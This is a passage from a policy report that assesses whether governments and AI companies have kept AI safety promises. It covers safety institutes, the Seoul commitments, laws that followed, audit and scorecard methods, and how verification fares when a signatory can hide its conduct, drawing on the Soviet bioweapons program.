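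| EU AI Office | Early 2024, to help apply the AI Act | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work | No general right | Yes, since August 2026, for models on the EU market |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit | C$50 million over five years | A small office that also funds outside researchers | No regular access publicly confirmed | None |
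| South Korean AI Safety Institute | November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit | Funded within a state research institute | About 30 planned at launch | No regular access publicly confirmed | None, but the science ministry can demand documents |

The two bodies with the best access to unreleased models have no power to demand it. The EU's AI Office can demand access, but its power applies to models already on the market and comes from a law that the European Commission proposed two and a half years before the Bletchley summit. An assessor should therefore record whether a body has access separately from whether it has the power to demand it. Voluntary access can come earlier and involve more cooperation, but a developer or a foreign government can end it within a day.

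An institute founded near the date of a summit deserves some suspicion, because the host government wants something to announce. France launched its institute on 31 January 2025, ten days before it hosted the Paris summit, as a partnership between existing public bodies with no legal structure of its own. Such an announcement can still lead to real work, and French experts have since taken part in international tests.

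### The American center under three names

The US AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" but said the center would still evaluate AI systems and help keep them secure. The second change is much less informative for an assessor. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains that President Trump ordered the executive branch in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the body is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

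Its mission has changed along with its name. According to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, a page from NIST, the US standards agency that houses it, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The center was founded alongside an international safety effort, and its job now includes resisting some of the rules that such an effort might produce.

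The center's testing program grew despite political signs in early 2025 that it would end. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the center's staff were not invited to the Paris summit that year and that the administration was planning to dismiss some of them. In May 2026 the center signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and it had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

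The public has seen less of the center's results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials told the center in June to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause may not have been immediate or complete, because NIST lists a 16 June assessment of a Chinese model. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The center's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

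The American government still has the testing capability it said it would develop, and more developers now cooperate with it. But outsiders can no longer check most of what the center finds, or whether a finding has ever delayed a release. An assessor should record the continued testing, reduced transparency and small budget, rather than just noting that the center's name no longer includes "safety".

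### What the network of institutes has produced

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union said they intended to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Their institutes formed an international network six months later. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and has refocused on the science of evaluating AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reported that members adopted the new name around the time of a meeting in San Diego, where Britain took over as coordinator.

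The network's joint tests are its most concrete product:

| Date | Subject | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A pilot to find out how testing methods affect results | Network members, with a report from NIST |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Singapore, Japan and the UK led; Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part |
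| July 2025 | AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK |

In the pilot, members ran the same model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and documented how they had set up each test so they could see when a difference in scores came from a difference in method. NIST presented lessons about procedure, not a verdict on the model. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) likewise describes the second exercise as a way to build a better shared method of testing in many languages. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in the third exercise.

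The United States helped found the network, but neither the Australian list for the second test nor the AI Security Institute's list for the third includes it. Those lists may leave out minor contributors, but the United States, which has the most frontier developers, does not seem to have played a leading part in either test.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Institutes have reason to adopt a common method even without penalties, but the guide does not require a developer or regulator to act when a model performs badly. An assessor can check whether the institutes' own reports follow the guide and whether any regulator has adopted it. If neither has happened by early 2028, the guide has probably had little effect outside the meetings that produced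 it.

### A promise that came with a date

Most AI declarations lack deadlines, but ministers at the AI Seoul Summit came close to setting one. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists ministers from 27 countries, including Britain and the United States but not China, and a representative of the European Union. They agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, the points at which a model's capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards. Examples of these capabilities were helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight.

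The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said countries had "set the ambition of developing proposals" with companies, civil society and academics, for discussion before the next summit, in France. Governments therefore gave a date for discussing proposals but none for agreeing on the thresholds themselves.

Some preparatory work followed. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic policy organization, held a public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI in 2024. Several companies described their own thresholds in their frontier safety policies. But the Paris summit opened in February 2025 without shared government thresholds, and neither its closing statement nor the Paris Declaration of November 2026 contained any.

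Two and a half years after the ministers met, a fair score would be "partly delivered" for the proposals and "not delivered" for the thresholds.

Ministers may have found the task harder than they expected. To agree on a threshold for help with biological weapons, they would have to decide how much help is too much, which test measures it, and who stops the model. Experts disagree about all three. That could explain the delay even if everyone acted in good faith, but not why the governments never published an account of their progress.

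Britain has since made another promise that an assessor can check. The Prime Minister's Office said that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. The standards are only "for discussion", so Britain could keep the promise just by publishing a document.

### Did the Seoul pledges lead to laws?

The companies that made pledges in Seoul had until the Paris summit to publish their frontier safety policies. Three later sets of rules cover similar topics.

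| | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | California's SB 53 | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published July 2025 | Signed September 2025 | Passed December 2024 |
| Main duty on the most advanced models | Write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Manage risks and report the results to the ministry |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act behind the code | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 30 million won, about $20,000, for ignoring an order to correct a breach |
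| Late 2026 | The Commission has had power to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August | In force since January | In force since January, with fines suspended for at least a year |

All three came after Seoul, which makes it tempting to credit the pledges. The earlier documents weaken that claim to different degrees.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and negotiators settled its rules on general-purpose models in December 2023. EU governments gave their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day companies announced their pledges in Seoul. The Act already called for a code of practice, so the pledges did not create that requirement. They may have influenced what the code says, since experts wrote it between late 2024 and mid-2025, when they could draw on several companies' safety policies. To show that influence, an assessor would compare successive drafts and look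 for ideas added after the drafters had studied those policies.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act apply to a developer whether or not it signs. Meta signed the Seoul pledges but refused to sign the code. A company may object to particular clauses, so one refusal proves little about its attitude to safety. But the refusal suggests that Meta saw a difference between a promise made at a summit and a document a regulator would use.

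The evidence of influence is stronger in California, though it points to company practice more than to the summit. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and argued that uneven reporting made a legal duty necessary. But the first of those frameworks predated the Seoul summit. In February 2024, three months before the summit, a California senator had introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety protocols. The governor vetoed it. The Seoul pledges may have made SB 53 easier to pass by giving companies less reason to call a published framework an unreasonable burden.

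South Korean legislators had been working on AI bills for years before their government hosted the summit. Hosting it probably drew more attention to the subject, and the Basic Act gives a legal basis to the safety institute that the government announced there. The summit therefore plausibly had some influence on the law. But the law covers much besides frontier AI, including support for the industry and labels on AI-generated content, so the summit explains the institute better than it explains the law as a whole.

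Whatever caused them, the laws change how much the old pledges matter. A company that dropped its safety framework in 2024 would have broken a promise, but in California today it could also be fined. An assessor who sees a company keep its framework under such a law therefore has to attribute much of the constraint to the law, and can no longer treat the company's behavior as evidence that the Seoul pledge works.

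### Movement in the other direction

Governments have also postponed or withdrawn rules since the first summits. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions. Negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states agreed in May 2026 to move the main deadline from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This is a retreat on those uses of AI, but it is weak evidence about frontier safety, because the duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and the Commission's power to enforce them began on time.

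Britain's Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to place binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models. That July, the new government repeated its intention to legislate, but more than two years later it has not introduced such a bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Narayan said a few days later that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", which leaves it free to decide that legislation is unnecessary.

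The nearest British substitute is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten security rules for services such as health and energy, bring data centers into scope, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. The Cabinet Office said the government would consider whether this regime could also cover serious AI incidents and near misses. Those reports could be useful, but the bill mainly regulates organizations that run essential services, while the original promise concerned companies that build the models. The government has now been silent about a frontier AI bill for longer than the waiting times suggested above, which counts as evidence that the promise has stalled.

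The United States has moved from a legal duty to voluntary cooperation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2026 Trump signed an order that calls for companies to voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to Gizmodo.

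The White House said on 3 August that it had finalized the framework for this testing, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework in September, so outsiders could not assess compliance with it (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Johnson reported that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds had urged the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory (2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

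The American reversal also shows why an assessor should note the legal form of each domestic measure. Trump could cancel the reporting duty in a day because Biden had created it by executive order. Undoing SB 53 would take a vote of California's legislature, a successful court challenge, or a federal law that overrides it. Even statutes are not entirely safe, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

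### Signs that policy and practice have separated

Decoupling is often visible in how a government sets up the responsible agency. The most obvious sign is an agency without powers, but this can mislead. The British institute lacks powers, yet companies let it test their models because they value its expertise and want good relations with the government. A better sign would be an agency that has been refused repeatedly and has neither reported the refusals nor asked for stronger powers. The 17-day interruption gave Britain a clear reason to seek a legal right of access, so whether the next bill includes one will be informative.

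An unfunded strategy is easier to identify. Narayan gave the example of laws to protect children in factories. Those that Parliament passed before 1833 achieved little because the state could not enforce them. It then appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. An assessor in 1834 could have counted the inspectors and predicted that most mill owners would never meet one. Similarly, if an AI testing team can examine six models a year and developers in its jurisdiction release 30, at least 24 will go untested, regardless of the national strategy.

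Agencies also produce reports that nobody has to answer. In November 2026 the British prime minister asked the AI Security Institute to publish a letter that had briefed him on growing risks, and announced a new cabinet committee on the same day. His response was quick but voluntary. In US aviation, by contrast, when the National Transportation Safety Board sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation after an accident, the secretary must reply within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. No AI safety institute in the comparison above can require a developer or minister to answer its findings in this way.

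## Scoring whether promises were kept

Budgets, staff and laws show whether a government is working on a promise. A compliance audit compares what each signatory has done with what the text requires. In the speed-limit example, that means comparing *A* with *L* and leaving out *B*, so an audit can show that a signatory kept its word but not that the promise changed its behavior. Several groups have audited promises about AI, and their scores range from under 20% to over 90%. They looked at different promises, but much of the spread comes from what each group decided to count.

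### Building an audit

An audit has five steps:

1. Choose the promises. The auditor scores all of them or picks a sample by a stated rule, such as every promise with a measurable result. An auditor who picks freely may favor promises that are already known to have succeeded or failed.
2. Write the criteria before looking at anyone's record. For the whistleblower promise in the Paris Declaration, "kept" could mean that a government runs a secure channel open to AI companies' employees and that the law protects people who use it. "Partly kept" could mean that only one of these exists.
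3. Decide what evidence to accept and set a cut-off date. Company documents, interviews and press reports can lead to different scores.
4. Have two people score every signatory separately, with a quotation or document behind each score.
5. Send signatories their draft scores and publish their replies. A score should change only if the reply contains evidence that meets the criteria.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong. An auditor who already knows that a company has published a two-page summary may decide that two pages are enough. The criteria should also separate "broken" from "no evidence found" and "does not apply", since merging them can greatly raise or lower a score.

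### The G7's high marks

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has scored summit promises for decades. It gives each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none, then converts the average to a percentage:

percentage = (average + 1) / 2 × 100

A promise that every member only partly kept therefore scores 50%, and one that half of them kept fully and half partly scores 75%.

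At the 2024 G7 summit in Apulia, Italy, leaders said they would try to "ensure" that AI makes working life more inclusive and job opportunities more equal. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gave full marks (+1) to any member that took at least four strong actions in the eleven months after the summit. Funding research on how AI will change work and adding AI to school curriculums both counted as strong actions. Seven of the eight members (the EU counts as one) scored +1 and France scored 0, for an average of 0.88, or 94%.

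Almost any rich country will take four such actions in eleven months. The scoring guidelines define "ensure" as making something certain to happen, but they give credit for actions without requiring evidence that work became more equal. They also count actions regardless of whether a government had planned them before the summit.

Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports that G7 members' compliance with AI promises has averaged 92% since 2018, compared with 78% for all subjects. He concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. But the 92% is an average of only four promises. A 2019 promise to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" scored 100%, and a 2021 promise to aim to rally partners around an open and human-centered approach scored 94%. A more definite promise from 2018, to promote retraining programs, including some aimed at women, scored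 lowest, at 75%.

These scores fit the objection by Downs and colleagues that high compliance may reflect easy promises, just as school orchestras make few mistakes in easy pieces. Four promises are too few to establish either that ease explains the high average or that the G7 is unusually reliable on AI. *G7 France*, a volume published for the 2026 summit, puts average compliance at 74% across 22 promises on digital subjects, slightly below the figure for all subjects.

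One remedy is to rate the depth of each promise before scoring it, then weight the scores by depth. Suppose leaders make an easy promise with a depth of 1 and keep it fully, and a hard one with a depth of 9 that scores 20%. The simple average is 60%, but the weighted average is (1 × 100 + 9 × 20) / 10, or 28%. Depth ratings are debatable because they depend on *B*, but leaving them out treats both promises as equally demanding.

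### What companies promised the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the text, and scores all 16 companies using documents they had published by the end of 2024.

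The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Results varied even more between promises.

| Promise | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Half of the companies make no such models and passed automatically |
| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only two had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government |
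| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The paper gives the average score for weight security as 22.9%, but the average can't exceed 21%, because only five companies scored above zero and none satisfied more than two of the three indicators. Assessors should check a scorecard's arithmetic before citing it.

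Low scores on weight security may partly reflect secrecy, because describing defenses in detail helps thieves. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found insufficient public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the low score on rewards for reporting flaws, since people need to know about a reward for it to attract reports.

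The scoring also treated companies inconsistently when a promise didn't apply to them. Companies that largely don't develop models could score zero for failing to guard model weights, even though they had little to protect, while companies without image models got full marks for marking images. The eight companies that do make sound or image models averaged about 84% for marking their output.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 76%. If each scorer answered "yes" about as often as "yes" appears in the final scores, Cohen's kappa would be roughly 0.51, meaning they reached about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. They blamed much of the disagreement on vague commitments, such as a general promise to "protect children". They refined their criteria as they scored, which made the criteria more precise but risked fitting them to what companies had already done.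 They published a reason for every score, so readers can check whether this happened.

The study measures compliance, and its results suggest how much selection may matter. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fit the commitments better. They recommend that companies report six months after signing on what they changed because of the promise, which would give an auditor a first estimate of *B*.

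### The Seoul pledges

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are easier to audit because they contain a deadline. In the text reproduced by AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies promise to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. They also promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below those thresholds.

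Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, listed twelve published policies, ten from original signatories and two from companies that had joined later. These audits, made within weeks of each other, imply that 38% of the original signatories had kept the whole pledge and 63% had at least published a policy.

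The number of published policies then stopped growing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted twelve among the 20 signatories in December. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies without a published framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting those two documents would raise the rate from 60% to 70%. By June 2026, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

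Three of the twelve policies, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were already public before the summit, as METR noted in 2024. The table uses the December 2025 count, first leaving out these three companies and then applying a stricter definition of success.

| What counts as success | All 20 signatories | The 17 with no policy before Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Published a policy | 12 (60%) | 9 (53%) |
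| The policy has capability thresholds | 9 (45%) | 6 (35%) |
| It has thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 (30%) | 3 (18%) |
| It scores at least 25% on SaferAI's rubric | 2 (10%) | 0 (0%) |

The third row is closest to the terms of the pledge. The three companies in its last column are Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

The rubric in the last row comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), and the median was 18%. A company whose policy matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%.

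These low scores do not mean that the companies broke the Seoul pledge, which did not include matching nuclear safety standards. The 25% cut-off in the table is also arbitrary, and G42 missed it by one point. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, so it would be worth having someone else check that score. Rankings also depend on the rubric. Stelling and colleagues score Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta's policy makes firmer written commitments, while the Future of Life Institute ranks Google DeepMind well ahead because it also considers research, testing and other conduct.

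The other nine policies appeared after the pledge, but some companies might have written one anyway to prepare for EU law. But the dates suggest that the pledge had some effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their policies in the first ten days of February 2025, and a company only preparing for regulation had no obvious reason to hurry for the summit. The pledge probably influenced when these companies published, and perhaps whether some did, but it seems to have had much less influence on what they were willing to write.

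### When keeping the promise was costly

Publishing a policy takes a developer a few months of staff time. Delaying or withholding a model can require a much larger sacrifice, so an auditor learns more from how signatories behave when keeping a promise could delay or prevent a launch.

Google made an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, available to the public in March 2025. It published the first model card for it, a summary of the model's abilities and test results, about three weeks later. Some 60 British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge, which requires companies to report their models' capabilities and limitations but doesn't say when. An auditor who read the pledge literally would have to score it as kept, though late, but a stricter one could call this a breach because people were using the model before they could read about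 its risks.

The case against xAI is stronger. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They add that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and that xAI dropped the thresholds from the final framework, released in August. xAI therefore removed a limit soon after its own model had passed it, unless the draft didn't count as a framework, in which case xAI had missed the February deadline for publishing one.

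Auditors disagree even about what is left. METR counts xAI's final policy among the nine with capability thresholds because it uses numerical benchmarks. Removing xAI would lower the count in the table's second row by one and leave the third row unchanged.

Companies with better records have also loosened their policies. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight new versions of Anthropic's policy since the company signed the Seoul pledge, including version 3.0 in February 2026, which the Future of Life Institute singles out for weakening the commitment to pause.

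One argument for such changes is that if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead and the world may be no safer. The Seoul text also allows companies' approaches to "evolve" as the science does, as long as they explain the changes publicly. But that clause covers how a company meets its commitments, and it is hard to read it as permission to drop one. The promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for competition.

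An auditor therefore has to choose which text to score against. A company that lowers its standard and then meets it will look fully compliant if the auditor uses the latest version. It is better to fix *L* at the wording the company signed, keep a copy of each later policy, and record every change as stricter, looser or neutral.

There is also evidence of restraint. The Future of Life Institute notes that in the first half of 2026 developers judged some models too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and in June the company released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public. Holding back a finished product is a real sacrifice, and an auditor should count it as compliance. It is weaker evidence that the pledge caused the decision, because Anthropic also had to worry about lawsuits, its reputation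 and the US government.

### How governments responded

Governments have mostly responded to missed promises by announcing new ones. At Bletchley in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access to their models. The British technology ministry told Computer Weekly that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves" when asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

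The British government listed the companies that signed the pledge but did not score whether they kept it. The last recorded update to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), added new signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. Outside groups did the scoring. California and the EU later went much further by legally requiring some developers to have safety frameworks, though neither law penalizes a company for having missed the Seoul deadline.

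### Signatories that grade themselves

Outside auditors often have to rely on what signatories tell them. The Future of Life Institute's index describes Anthropic's safety framework as "substantially implemented", based on Anthropic's own answer to a survey. Such answers are more convincing when they are unflattering, because a company has little reason to invent them. For example, OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

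The G7 relies on self-reports to monitor its voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, issued in 2023 and known as the Hiroshima code. According to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, members asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how companies applied the code. Since February 2025 companies have been able to fill in a questionnaire on seven topics, including risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. Six developers in the Future of Life Institute's index are based in G7 countries. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed reports, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had not.

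The companies all answer the same questions, so readers can compare their answers and check whether their later actions contradict them. But nobody inspects the companies to confirm what they report, and a company that would look bad can choose not to file. An assessor should treat a report as a set of specific claims to check, and a missing report as weak evidence of poor practice.

Global health shows a risk of relying mainly on self-reports. Under the International Health Regulations, governments rate their own readiness for outbreaks every year. Deol, Hannon and colleagues (2025) write in *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* that experts routinely question these ratings because governments can manipulate them. The World Health Organization responded by introducing evaluations by outside experts, but countries can decline them, and their use remains limited. If the countries that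 invite evaluators are the ones that expect to do well, the outside scores may be more accurate for each country evaluated but still make the world look better prepared than it is.

Negotiators of the pandemic treaty adopted in 2025 replaced the word "compliance" with "monitoring implementation". Deol and colleagues recommend combining self-reports with independent review. The same combination would suit the Hiroshima code. The OECD could choose a few answers at random each year and ask an outside expert to verify them, so that companies filling in the form would not know which answers would be checked.

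### Whether scores change behavior

The best evidence that public scores can influence governments comes from subjects other than AI. In 2015 the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and even more likely if it placed them on a watch list. Kelley and Simmons argue that grades work through social pressure, because they are easy to compare and journalists, activists and other governments can use them.

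The United States can also withhold some aid from countries in the lowest tier, so the grades were not the only pressure. A new law against trafficking also doesn't necessarily reduce trafficking. A nonprofit that publishes an AI scorecard has no aid to withhold, so its scorecard should probably have a smaller effect.

The Seoul pledge offers a modest test of whether scoring companies changes their behavior. Six companies received an F in February 2025, yet METR's count of published policies was no higher in December than in March, so bad grades did not lead the remaining signatories to publish in that time. Several companies that already had frameworks later expanded them, but the Future of Life Institute notes that they did so as American and European legal deadlines approached. These companies may have learned from their scores what to improve, but acted because of the law.

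When scores do matter, the people being scored learn how to raise them. The World Bank used to rank countries by how easy their rules made it to run a business. Kelley and Simmons, with Rush Doshi, reported in 2019 that governments changed regulations to climb the ranking. The bank collected its data for India in Mumbai and Delhi, so reforms in those two cities could raise the whole country's score. The bank abandoned the ranking in 2021 after investigators found that staff had improperly altered data for several countries, including China.

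AI developers could raise their scores just as easily. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies control their own results by deciding what to publish. On SaferAI's rubric, a company with the median score could triple it by copying the best paragraphs from its competitors' policies, without changing how it tests its models. That would carry some risk in California, where the state can fine a large developer for violating its own framework. But the threat of a fine also gives developers a reason to write "we may consider" instead of "we will", which makes a violation harder to prove.

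Auditors can make gaming harder by scoring conduct alongside documents, such as whether a company published test results before each of its last five releases. They should also score only what signatories promised. The Future of Life Institute's index includes whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether its leaders endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Both may indicate a company's attitude, but neither was part of the Seoul pledge, so the overall grade doesn't measure compliance with it.

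Governments' summit promises have had less scrutiny of this kind than companies' pledges. After the New Delhi summit of February 2026, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by large technology companies, said in *Building Momentum* that it would track progress on what participants had agreed at all four summits. Its contacts in companies and governments could help it find evidence that outsiders miss, but could also make it reluctant to embarrass its partners. The first things to check are therefore whether it publishes its criteria before its scores and whether it names the signatories that fail.

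## Checking conduct that a signatory can hide

Public audits and self-reports work best when anyone can see whether a signatory kept its promise, as with a published safety policy. Other AI promises concern what happens inside a data center or a weapon, so a lack of reported breaches may mean that the signatory is complying or that nobody was in a position to notice a breach.

### How much a clean record proves

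Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a signatory is secretly breaking a promise. A monitor then watches for a year and finds nothing. If *d* is the probability that the monitor would have caught a breach, and it never accuses an innocent party, then

odds of a breach after a clean year = odds before × (1 − *d*)

| Chance of catching a breach | Odds of a breach after a clean year | Probability of a breach |
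|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.9 to 1 | 47% |
| 5 in 10 | 0.5 to 1 | 33% |
| 9 in 10 | 0.1 to 1 | 9% |

A year with no detected breaches is weak evidence of compliance if the monitor would catch only one breach in ten, and much stronger evidence if it would catch nine in ten. Even with the better monitor, a rival who began 90% sure that the other side was cheating would put the probability at 47% after such a year. Hostile states therefore need more verification than friendly ones to reach the same confidence.

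Evidence from weak monitoring can accumulate over time. If a monitor has a one-in-ten chance each year of catching a signatory that is cheating, ten years without a detection multiply the odds of cheating by 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, which lowers the probability from 50% to 26%. This works only if each year brings a fresh chance of discovery. Ten clean years provide no more evidence than one if the signatory is cheating in a building that the monitor never visits.

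Real monitors also make false accusations. Suppose 10 of 100 signatories are cheating, and a monitor flags 90% of the cheaters and 20% of the rest. It will flag 9 cheaters and 18 honest signatories, so two-thirds of its accusations will be wrong. Governments then need a way to follow up an accusation, such as a visit.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that Britain's draft included on-site verification, but that the United States and the Soviet Union removed it when they negotiated the final text. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program.

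The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 but kept developing biological weapons. Its program grew to 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. By 1990 it had tested 13 biological agents for use as weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that the program was even more secret than the nuclear one because the convention was about to make it illegal. The treaty may therefore have led the Soviet Union to hide its weapons more carefully without stopping it from making them.

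One clue that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention came in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the convention provided no inspectors to check that claim. Other countries could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

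The West learned how large the program was only in 1989, when the director of one of its institutes defected to Britain. Leitenberg reports that American and British officials then raised the matter with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the program, repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and Russia agreed to open its military facilities to visitors, but talks on how to do so collapsed in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to visitors in 2014.

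The United States had the reverse problem of showing that it had ended its biological weapons program. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons facilities that were becoming cancer laboratories, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that the KGB had briefed them that the American program was continuing. One tour can't show that a country has no secret laboratory elsewhere.

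By this report's definitions, the convention at first did little to constrain the two powers that settled its text. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it would probably have complied anyway, and the Soviet Union did not comply. The ban may have mattered more later, by making it harder for an American government to restart its weapons program. An observer in 1985 would have found no proven breaches, but would have been badly wrong to treat that as evidence of compliance.

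### What inspectors found and missed

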